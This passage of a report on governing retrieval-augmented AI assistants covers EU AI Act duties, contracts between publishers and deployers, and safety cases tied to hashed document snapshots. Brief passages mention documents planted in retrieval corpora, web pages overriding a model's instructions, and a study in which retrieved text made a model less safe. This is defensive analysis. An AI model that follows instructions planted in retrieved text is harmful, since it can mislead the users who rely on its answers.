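PC Gamer quotes a translation in which the court holds Google responsible because "it alone has influence over the AI's offering". Outsiders can also influence a search summary, as the BBC reporter did when his hot-dog page changed one within a day. The court's reasoning fits this case better. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that no outside sources supported the scam claims, so the fault probably arose when the model wrote the summary.

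If a website had made the false claim first, the court might also have had to consider the website's share of the blame. Neither case settles how a deployer and a corpus owner should divide responsibility for a false document.

### When new documents make a new system

Moffatt and the publishers went to court after the wrong answers had appeared. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm. From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of a high-risk system will have to carry out a conformity assessment before release and a new one after a "substantial modification".

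Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy and robustness, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

The definition covers changes to "an AI system", so it matters whether the corpus is part of the system. Schnurr thinks adding data sources can alter a system's risks, and lists it with adding tools and revising the standing instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, also supports a broad reading because it covers any change that may affect compliance.

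But the recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, both far larger changes than a new page. The Act also has a separate term, "input data", for data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. Retrieved documents fit that description well. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. On this reading, a hospital that replaces a guideline has changed the input but not the system, like a radiologist who loads a new scan. The comparison is weak because a scan affects the result for one patient, while a guideline can affect the advice for all of them.

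If the corpus counts as part of the system, a company that updates its documents every day would still need far fewer than 365 assessments a year, because changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment don't require a new one. Schnurr also points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything that a modification leaves unaffected. For a RAG system, the provider could compare the chunks retrieved before and after an update and retest the questions where they differ.

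The new assessment may not involve an outside body, because under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring. This makes reassessment cheaper, but it also means that no outsider has to review a provider's decision that a change was too small to require one.

Much therefore depends on what the provider foresaw. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined in advance the changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance". The recital describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, so an overnight index refresh probably doesn't count. An assistant that stores its own answers as new documents comes closer to learning in this sense.

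The exception's wording is still a good model for document updates, because it requires the provider to predict the system's performance as well as the change. The shop's Christmas page would fail that standard. It was predictable that the shop would add pages, but nobody had worked out how this one would affect the answer about a faulty kettle.

The table applies the definition to five changes. These are readings of the law, and a regulator might disagree.

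| Change to a high-risk system's corpus | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New edition of a guideline the provider already uses | probably not | the provider can plan for it and set limits |
| New page on a subject already covered | unclear | the addition was foreseeable, but its effect on other answers may not have been |
| Guidance on children added to an assistant for adults | probably | the assistant can now serve a different purpose |
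| Staff reviews added to a hiring tool, which the company then uses for promotions | likely, in Schnurr's view, if the provider did not assess it | new data and a new use |
| Live web search in place of reviewed documents | probably | strangers can now influence the answers |

A provider could avoid reassessment by describing future changes very broadly, for example by stating that "documents may change." Such a statement would be poor evidence that the system stays accurate. Schnurr argues that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

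The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. He recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to his paper's series and would benefit from a lenient rule, but the periodic check is a sensible safeguard.

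### When a deployer becomes the provider

A hospital that buys an assistant and adds its own guidance may take on more duties than it expects. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the amended text of the law, lists three ways in which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system stays high-risk.
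- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital's documents amount to a substantial modification, the hospital replaces the original supplier as the provider of that particular system. The hospital then needs a conformity assessment for a product it did not design.

The supplier normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, now specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. For a RAG assistant, a useful list of known failures would include questions where one document tends to displace another.

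The third route requires no change to the software. A company could load job descriptions and CVs into a general-purpose assistant and have it rank the applicants. Ranking applicants makes the use high-risk, however many documents the company uploads.

Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The supplier of a hospital's assistant might therefore learn about a new set of local documents only when something goes wrong.

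### Whether a publisher is a supplier

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a corpus counts as a component, the publisher of a drug reference would need such an agreement with the maker of a medical assistant.

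A guideline assistant can't do its job without guidelines, so they are a component in the ordinary sense of the word. The argument is stronger if the publisher sells a data feed designed for AI systems, since the feed is also a service.

The wording suggests otherwise, because the list is about technology and doesn't mention data or documents. When lawmakers revised it in 2026, they added AI models but not documents. A publisher may also not know that an assistant retrieves its public web pages, in which case it can't sign an agreement with the company behind the assistant.

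A company that builds a high-risk system should therefore ask for the agreement, whatever the legal answer is. The amended Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. Those terms could include a clause on notice of corrections, which publishers and AI companies could use even if the law didn't oblige them to.

### A test that counts only training

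The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, and a company that modifies one can become the provider of the modified model. Schnurr cites the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, under which this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the guidelines compare the computation used to train the modification with the computation used to train the original. The modifier normally becomes a provider if its share is more than a third:

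$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Using a new corpus does not train the language model, so the numerator is zero. Embedding a billion documents takes a lot of computation, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Changing the documents therefore cannot trigger the test, however much it alters the answers. An and colleagues' Wikipedia paragraphs made Llama-3-8B much less safe, but adding them would not count as a modification under the test.

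The result is reasonable for a rule about models, because the model is the same. But it leaves only the rules on substantial modification to cover changes in documents, and those rules apply only to high-risk systems. Neither set of rules covers the shop's returns assistant, so if it gives a customer the wrong time limit, the customer's main protection is a claim like Moffatt's.

### Poisoned documents and feedback loops

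Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Where appropriate, a provider must guard against data poisoning, which the article describes as an attack on the training data. A document planted in a retrieval corpus doesn't fit this description, because the model isn't trained on it.

The same article covers inputs designed to make a model err. If retrieved text counts as input, a planted document should be covered, so the provider of a high-risk assistant would be unwise to ignore such attacks. A document that gives a wrong dose by mistake is not an attack, so only the general accuracy requirement would cover it.

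Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A system that saves its own answers and retrieves them later has the same problem, although its weights never change. Its answers change automatically with what it has stored, so a provider would be making a poor argument if it told a regulator that the system doesn't learn.

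### What each party can see and do

The law leaves much of the division of work to contracts. A fair contract should give each duty to whoever can carry it out. In this table, the deployer has built its own assistant from a licensed model and licensed documents:

| | Model provider | Deployer | Corpus owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | the prompts sent to its service, if its terms allow it to look | questions, retrieved chunks, answers and its own copy of the documents | the text and its editing history, but usually no questions or answers |
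| Can test | the model, with documents of its own choosing | the whole system | whether the text is true and up to date |
| Can change | the weights, and filters on its service | the index, search settings, instructions and choice of documents | the text |
| Can withdraw | a hosted model, as Google did with two embedding models | the assistant, a topic or a document | future access, and existing copies only if the licence provides for it |

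Only the deployer can test the documents, the search and the model together, so it should be responsible for faults that arise from the combination, such as an accurate page displacing a better one. A publisher's promise that its pages are accurate would not have helped the customer with the kettle, because every page in that case was already accurate.

The deployer usually can't check whether a dose is medically correct, so the publisher should be responsible for the text and for telling customers about corrections. The model provider should be responsible for how the model handles the text it receives, and should give notice before changing or retiring the model.

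Standard licences can leave the deployer responsible for errors in both the model and the documents. Mistral-7B comes under the Apache 2.0 licence and Wikipedia's text under a Creative Commons licence. Both licences provide the material "as is" and disclaim warranties as far as the law allows. A company that builds an assistant from the two pays no licence fees, but it has no supplier to hold responsible for the assistant's mistakes. A paid contract may be better, but the deployer has to check what it promises about corrections, since a contract can permit copying a text without requiring the supplier to keep it accurate.

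### A dose corrected overnight

Suppose a hospital has built an assistant that retrieves pages from a licensed drug reference. For 90 days, one page lists a drug's maximum daily dose as 40 mg when it should be 20 mg. On Tuesday afternoon, the publisher corrects the page without telling anyone. The hospital's index refreshes at 2 a.m., and on Wednesday the assistant answers "20 mg" to the question it answered with "40 mg" the day before.

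The assistant now gives the right dose, but if doctors asked about the drug four times a day, they received about 360 answers with the wrong dose before the correction. Some of their patients may still be taking 40 mg, and the hospital won't look for them because nobody there knows that the old figure was an error.

The publisher knew about the error but not about the 360 answers. The hospital had a log of the answers but didn't know about the error. The model provider could not have known about either, and its model repeated the retrieved text accurately both times.

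A sound contract would bring the two pieces of information together:

| Who gives notice | To whom | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | the hospital and every other licensee | when it corrects the page, or earlier if it confirms the error first | old and new text, how long the error was there, and a label marking it as a safety correction |
| Hospital | its doctors | the same day | the right dose, and a warning about earlier answers |
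| Hospital | the doctors who asked about the drug | as soon as it has searched its log | the answers they received, so that they can check their patients |
| Hospital | the regulator | if a patient has suffered serious harm, or whenever else the law requires it | what happened and which snapshots were involved |
| Hospital | publisher | at once, if the hospital finds an error first | the page and the reason for doubt |

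Aviation suppliers have 72 hours to report errors. That would be too long for an error in this dose, because doctors would receive another 12 wrong answers in the meantime. A deadline of a few hours would suit a drug reference better, and the publisher could automate the notice.

The hospital doesn't need to notify the model provider unless the assistant keeps answering "40 mg" after the refresh. If it does, the hospital should first check whether another page still has the old dose. If the prompt contained only the new figure, the model may be relying on what it learned in training, and the hospital should tell the provider.

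The refresh probably isn't a substantial modification if the hospital's original assessment allowed for corrections from this publisher. Otherwise, it is unclear who made the modification. The publisher edited the page, but it makes no sense to treat it as the provider of a medical system it may never have seen. The better answer is that the hospital made the change, because it chose to refresh the index automatically, even though none of its staff acted at the time.

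An injured patient would probably claim against the hospital first, as Moffatt claimed against the airline. The contract should let the hospital recover costs from the publisher for harm caused by the wrong page or by late notice. If the publisher had given notice on Tuesday and the assistant was still giving the old dose on Friday, the hospital should pay for any harm caused by the later answers.

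Some publishers will refuse these terms, or charge a lot for them. In that case, the hospital can compare each night's copy with the previous one and hold back any page where a dose has changed until a pharmacist has read it. The comparison can't show whether the publisher has corrected an error or made one, so the pharmacist will have to ring the publisher and ask.

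## Putting the corpus into a safety case

The hospital's assistant gave a wrong dose for 90 days while its model and search worked as designed. A safety case based only on tests of the model would have seemed valid for all 90 days. A contract can specify who corrects the page and who warns the doctors. The hospital also needs an argument that the assistant is safe with the documents it currently retrieves from, so it has to decide how its safety case will treat those documents.

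### Three ways to draw the boundary

The hospital could assess every snapshot as part of the system. The best argument for this is that the retrieved chunks help determine the answer, so tests with other documents are tests of a different system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach that supports this position. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.) The weakness is that a hospital that doesn't have the resources to assess every nightly update may delay updates its patients need.

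Another option is to leave the corpus outside the boundary and state what the case assumes about it, for example that every page comes from the publisher's current edition. Lee and colleagues list such claims, where safety holds only under specific constraints, among the standard elements of AI safety cases. This approach reflects what each party can judge, because the hospital can't tell whether a dose is medically correct and the publisher should be able to. It also lets engineers check the assumptions when the system changes. Under a standard quoted in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, they should compare any later change to a system's deployment with the assumptions in its safety case.

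The easiest conditions to write cover only single documents. A shop could require every page to be accurate, current and approved, and its Christmas page would meet all three. A better condition is that the page on faulty electrical goods must appear in the prompt whenever a test question is about a faulty kettle. But the shop can check this only by running its test searches on the new snapshot, which is already a large part of assessing the snapshot.

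The hospital could also ask its assessor to approve its process for selecting, testing, releasing and reversing updates, and then to sample the results. US aviation regulators take a similar approach to navigation databases, and a PCCP applies the same idea to medical devices. This approach handles frequent change best, but an organisation can follow its process and still release a bad update, as CrowdStrike did when its faulty file passed the validator.

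Assessing the process is the best default for a corpus that changes often, provided the process includes running the test searches on every new snapshot. These searches take few resources, and a search for the kettle question would have revealed the Christmas page. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, the safety case should also identify the snapshot used for each test result. The hospital should rely on assumptions only for things it can't check itself, and have a way to notice when one fails.

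### Safety cases that change after release

Safety engineers in aviation have worked on that last problem for years. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases that engineers keep revising while a system is in use. Denney told NASA that people had unfairly criticised safety cases because of a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it" (NASA, *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, 2020).

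Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, attach measurable indicators to the claims and assumptions in a safety case. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which engineers measure the metric. In their example, an aircraft uses a camera to steer itself along a runway, and one indicator allows at most one sideways overrun in a million taxi operations. A hospital could similarly require that the passage on kidney disease reaches the prompt for at least 999 of every 1,000 questions about doses for kidney patients.

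Indicators are meant to reveal practical drift, a gradual rise in risk that people overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the aircraft example, operators might allow planes to stray further from the centreline so they clear the runway faster. A hospital might let more and more staff add pages without review because nobody has complained.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) also attaches conditions to individual pieces of evidence. If monitoring shows that a condition no longer holds, the software colours that evidence red. Under the paper's strict rule, a claim turns red if any claim supporting it is red. For a RAG system, the condition could be that the live snapshot is the one the team tested. But if the corpus changes every night, the main claim would turn red every morning, and staff would soon ignore it. It would be better to check separately for each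 test question that its prompt hasn't changed, and to make that the condition on its result.

One of their formulas needs changing before anyone applies it to documents. If an event happened $m$ times in $N$ missions, they expect it to happen $t$ times in the next $k$:

$$t = k\,\frac{m}{N}$$

If it happens more often than that, they recalculate its probability from all the missions together. Suppose a hospital's assistant gave ten wrong doses in 10,000 answers, then five in the first 500 after an update. The formula predicts 0.5 wrong doses in 500 answers, so the hospital would notice the increase. But the combined rate is 15 in 10,500, or 0.14%, while the new snapshot's rate is 1%, so the hospital should restart the count with every new snapshot.

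Research on the most advanced AI models has paid less attention to what happens after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open when and how developers should update a case after deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticise work in this field for concentrating on the decision to deploy, which they compare to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests. In a RAG system, the evidence behind that decision may be out of date within a day because the corpus can change.

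Updating a case is difficult because its parts depend on each other, so one change can require many others. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a ripple effect. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes limiting it by dividing the case into connected modules and rechecking their assumptions while the system runs. A hospital could put everything about its documents in one module and leave the modules on staff training and computer security alone when a guideline changes.

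### Building and pinning a snapshot

To tie evidence to a snapshot, the team needs an identifier that changes whenever the snapshot does. A date or a folder name won't do, because someone can edit a file without changing either. The team can build the identifier from content hashes:

1. Save a copy of every source document and compute its hash.
2. Extract the text, split it into chunks and hash each chunk together with its identifier, edition and dates.
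3. Combine the chunk hashes into one root hash, using a hash tree.
4. Build the index, keep its files and hash them too.
5. Write a manifest, a file that lists all these hashes, the embedding model, the chunking rule, the value of *k* and the other retrieval settings.
6. Hash the manifest to get the snapshot's identifier, then sign it and store it where people who edit the documents can't change it.

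The team should keep the built index as well as the instructions for building it. Suzuki found that two indexes made from the same chunks can return different results, so a rebuilt index may not behave like the one the team tested.

To pin the snapshot, the team sets the live system to read only the snapshot with that identifier. When the system starts, it recomputes the hashes and loads only files that match. The team can then release an update by changing one setting, and roll it back by restoring the old value. The team should also clear any stored answers, or users may keep receiving answers from the withdrawn snapshot.

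Rollback also requires the embedding model that made the old vectors, so it fails if the provider has retired that model.

Keeping old snapshots is cheap. A million chunks of 1,200 bytes take up 1.2 GB, and their vectors, each made of 1,000 four-byte numbers, add 4 GB. Twelve monthly snapshots need about 62 GB, which costs around $1.25 a month at $0.02 per GB.

### How one edit changes the root hash

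In a hash tree, software combines the hashes of neighbouring chunks in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. The example below uses the shop's four chunks and a toy rule that anyone can check. The rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last three digits. Someone then changes "two years" to "two weeks" in chunk B.

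| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A: thirty days for most goods | 412 | 412 |
| B: faulty electrical goods | 087 | 341 |
| C: the returns desk | 655 | 655 |
| D: Christmas presents | 230 | 230 |
| A and B combined | 845 | 623 |
| C and D combined | 575 | 575 |
| Root | 560 | 894 |

The edit changes B, the pair that contains B, and the root. To find the edit, the team compares the two trees from the top down and can skip C and D, because their combined number is the same in both. In a tree with a million chunks, the team would find a single edit within about 20 steps.

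The toy rule has only 1,000 possible results, so two different corpora could easily share a root. A real method such as SHA-256 has so many possible results that nobody is known to have found two texts with the same hash.

The root shows whether two snapshots are identical, but not whether their contents are true. The number 894 identifies the corpus with the false rule just as precisely as 560 identifies the one with the true rule. The size of the change in the root also doesn't indicate how important the edit was, because correcting a comma would alter the root as thoroughly as changing a dose.

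### What provenance records can establish

Provenance records, which show where a document came from and who changed it, fill some of this gap. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives software a common way to write them. It connects entities such as documents, activities such as edits, and agents such as people or organisations. A shop could record that its returns manager edited version 6 of a page on 3 December to produce version 7, and that a named program then made chunk B from version 7.

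PROV doesn't authenticate the history it describes, so anyone who can write to the records can enter a false one. The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) lets a publisher attach a digitally signed statement about a file's origin, together with a hash of the file, so that software can detect any later change to the statement or the file.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
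|---|---|---|
| Content hash | the text is the same as before | who wrote it |
| PROV record | what the record-keeper entered about the text's history | whether the entry is honest |
| C2PA statement | who signed it, and that the file hasn't changed since | whether the signed statement is true |
| Publisher's signature on a data feed | the data came from someone with the publisher's key | whether this is the latest edition |

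A valid signature would not have prevented the 40 mg error, because the publisher had issued the wrong page. It would help against a planted document falsely attributed to the publisher. Someone could still send the hospital last year's edition with its genuine signature, so the publisher should also sign the edition number and expiry date.

Chunking can also break the link to a signature, because C2PA's signature covers a file and the retriever may return one paragraph of extracted text. The hospital should therefore check the signature when it imports the file, and record the result with each chunk in the manifest. It can then trace an unsigned paragraph to the signed file it came from.

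### Several editions in one snapshot

Pinning the corpus to one snapshot doesn't stop a system from answering with an old document, because that snapshot may contain several editions. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested this with 100 questions on 34 software documents. One question was about a function's stability in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running programs. Ordinary RAG also retrieved passages about versions 14 and 16, which described the function differently.

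VersionRAG links the editions of each document in order and stores the changes between them. A language model classifies each question as being about the content of an edition, the list of editions, or a change between two. The system then searches only the relevant part. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-R1 70B, the best of the three language models tested. GraphRAG is a method that links the people, things and ideas mentioned in documents.

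| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |
| 20 about lists of versions | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| 20 about changes between versions | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The overall scores understate the problem because 40 of the 100 questions didn't depend on the version. The scores for each category imply that ordinary RAG answered 35 of those 40 correctly, but only 23 of the 60 that did (38%). VersionRAG answered 36 of the 40 and 54 of the 60 correctly, so nearly all its advantage came from handling versions better.

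It still struggled with changes that no changelog mentioned, and got six of those ten questions right. Huwiler and colleagues warn that this accuracy may be too low for compliance or security work. The test was small and covered only software documentation, so medical guidelines with different numbering might cause more trouble.

VersionRAG also uses a language model to build its index. When Huwiler and colleagues built the index with the smaller Llama 3 8B and kept DeepSeek for answering, accuracy fell from 90% to 74%. A team that uses such a system has to record the indexing model in the manifest, because replacing it can change the answers even if the documents and answering model stay the same.

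If a hospital never needs old guidelines, a simpler solution is to keep withdrawn editions out of the live index and store them in an archive for investigations.

### Safety claims tied to a hash

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, proposes a way for software to connect test results with the exact files they apply to. In this Composable Assurance Framework, each safety claim is a record with six parts. A hospital might fill one in like this:

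| Part | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Property | dose accuracy |
| Description | the assistant gives no dangerous doses for adults |
| Metric | dangerous answers among 3,000 test questions |
| Value | 0 |
| Evidence | the snapshot's hash and a link to the test log |
| Context | the model version, the prompt and the types of patient |

If someone edits a document, the snapshot's hash no longer matches the record, and release software can block the update until there is new evidence. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it. Zhao also proposes signed expert reviews for matters that can't be expressed as a number.

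Zhao's example is a RAG chatbot whose 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy score of 0.95. A team adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with a score of 0.80. To avoid checking the whole collection again, the software calculates a weighted average:

$$\frac{0.95\times 8000+0.80\times 2000}{10000}=0.92$$

That is a reasonable score for the collection, but a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers. If half of users' questions retrieve only the new documents and the other half only the old ones, the average accuracy of the text they retrieve is 0.875. Adding the shop's Christmas page would also raise the collection's score or leave it unchanged, because the page is accurate, even though it caused the wrong answer about the kettle.

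In the second half of the example, the live chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Zhao's policy requires a rate below 3% and automatically restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. But Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had started asking about subjects the documents didn't cover well. The previous version may not cover them any better, so restoring it could remove useful updates and leave the error rate unchanged.

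The framework is a prototype, and Zhao presents the example as a proof of concept. Tying each test result to a hash is worth adopting now. The rules for combining scores still need to be tested on real updates by comparing the predicted scores with the answers users receive. Until then, a team should use the records to decide what to retest, but not as a reason to skip retesting.

### A short safety case for a dose assistant

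Here is how a hospital could put these pieces together for an assistant that answers doctors' questions about doses. The details are invented.

**Claim.** When the hospital's doctors ask about doses for adults, fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The claim applies to model version M3 and snapshot S41.

**Argument.** The test questions are a random sample of what doctors ask, pharmacists judged every answer, and the live system uses the same model, prompt and snapshot as the test.

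**Evidence.** M3 answered 3,000 questions using snapshot S41 and gave no dangerous answers, so by the $3/n$ rule the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The import log shows a valid publisher signature for every page. In a rehearsal, staff restored snapshot S40 in 35 minutes.

**Assumptions.** The publisher's doses are correct, and the hospital receives notice of corrections. Doctors keep asking similar questions. The hospital checks this each month against a new sample. M3's provider doesn't change the model. The hospital checks this with a daily set of questions.

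The evidence doesn't stay valid for ever, so the case also lists the events that end its validity:

| Event | What expires | What the hospital does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new snapshot changes the chunks for some test questions | the results for those questions | keeps S41 live |
| The provider replaces M3 | all 3,000 results | stays on M3 if it can, or else suspends the assistant |
| The publisher corrects a dose | the results for that drug | blocks questions about the drug |
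| S41 has been live for 31 days | the assumption that its doses are current | sends doctors to the publisher's website |
| The children's ward wants to use the assistant | nothing, but the claim doesn't cover children | keeps it off that ward |
| Engineers use the test questions to fix faults | the 0.1% bound | draws a new random sample |

The last event is easy to overlook. If the engineers repair the assistant until it answers the same 3,000 questions correctly, the lack of errors shows that they fixed those answers, but it is weak evidence about how the assistant would answer other questions.

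### The cost of retesting and the cost of waiting

If the claim names a snapshot, each update needs new evidence, but only for the questions whose prompts change. If a nightly update changes the chunks for 30 of the 3,000 questions, a pharmacist who needs two minutes per answer spends an hour a night checking the new answers, or 365 hours a year. A monthly release needs fewer checks, because a question whose chunks change five times in a month needs only one new answer.

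A supplier could also share its test results for the national guidance, with the snapshot's hash, so that each hospital checks only the effects of its local documents. If this still costs too much, the hospital should limit the assistant to less dangerous questions, because leaving the documents out of the safety case would save money without making the answers safer.

The opposite objection is that slower releases leave a pinned system giving outdated answers. This risk is serious because an assistant that gives last year's doses can still pass its tests if the expected answers are as old as the documents. The safety case therefore needs a maximum age for the snapshot, such as the 31 days in the example, and an emergency procedure like the one in the update plan for corrections that can't wait.

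### Erasing a person's data from an old snapshot

European data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. This can conflict with safety investigators' wish for the organisation to keep every old snapshot of its corpus unchanged, for example when a former patient successfully asks a hospital to remove a note containing their name and diagnosis.

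The hospital has to remove the note from the current corpus, and from old snapshots and backups where the law requires it. It should also delete the note's vector, because software can sometimes reconstruct text from vectors. If the hospital misses an old snapshot, a later rollback could bring the note back, so it should keep a list of erased chunk identifiers and delete those chunks from any snapshot before restoring it.

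If the hospital deletes the text but keeps its hash in the hash tree, the old root still verifies all the other chunks. However, anyone who guesses a short text correctly can confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, the hospital can add a random secret to each chunk before hashing it, and delete the secret along with the text. Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data depends on the circumstances, so the hospital should take legal advice before relying on this method.

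The right has exceptions, including for data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. These may justify keeping a particular log entry about a harmed patient, but they only weakly justify keeping every patient's notes in case an engineer wants to replay an answer. According to Habli and colleagues, privacy also belongs in the safety argument itself. They use "balanced" to describe a case that addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns.

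Erasing a chunk also changes the system, because another chunk takes its place in the prompt. The hospital should rerun its test searches after each deletion and record which old results it can no longer reproduce. The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to keep personal data out of the shared corpus.

### Documents that nobody can freeze

A safety case can't specify a snapshot of the live web, and a provider can't test every user's memories in advance. The provider can log the text the system used for each answer, along with a hash of it. This preserves evidence about past answers, but the system may retrieve text nobody has tested when it answers the next question.

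For such systems, it is safer to make claims that hold whatever the search returns. Lee and colleagues describe capability-based claims, which are claims that a system is safe because its designers have restricted what it can do. For example, a travel assistant that can read web pages but has no access to private data or payments can't leak a company's files or spend a customer's money, whatever pages an attacker plants, though it can still repeat a lie about a hotel.

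A hospital could apply the same principle by letting its assistant search the web for background reading while taking every dose from a reviewed table. The software would have to block any dose that isn't in the table, because a web page might override an instruction to the model. The safety case could then base its claim about doses on a named snapshot of the table rather than on the web.

Some uses depend on documents that are too new to have been reviewed, as when a doctor wants advice on a disease outbreak that began yesterday. Monitoring can show how the assistant has done so far, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend watching for unexpected changes in a system's environment after release. But past results are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle newer pages. The hospital can let the assistant find and link to those pages, and leave the advice to a doctor who has read them.
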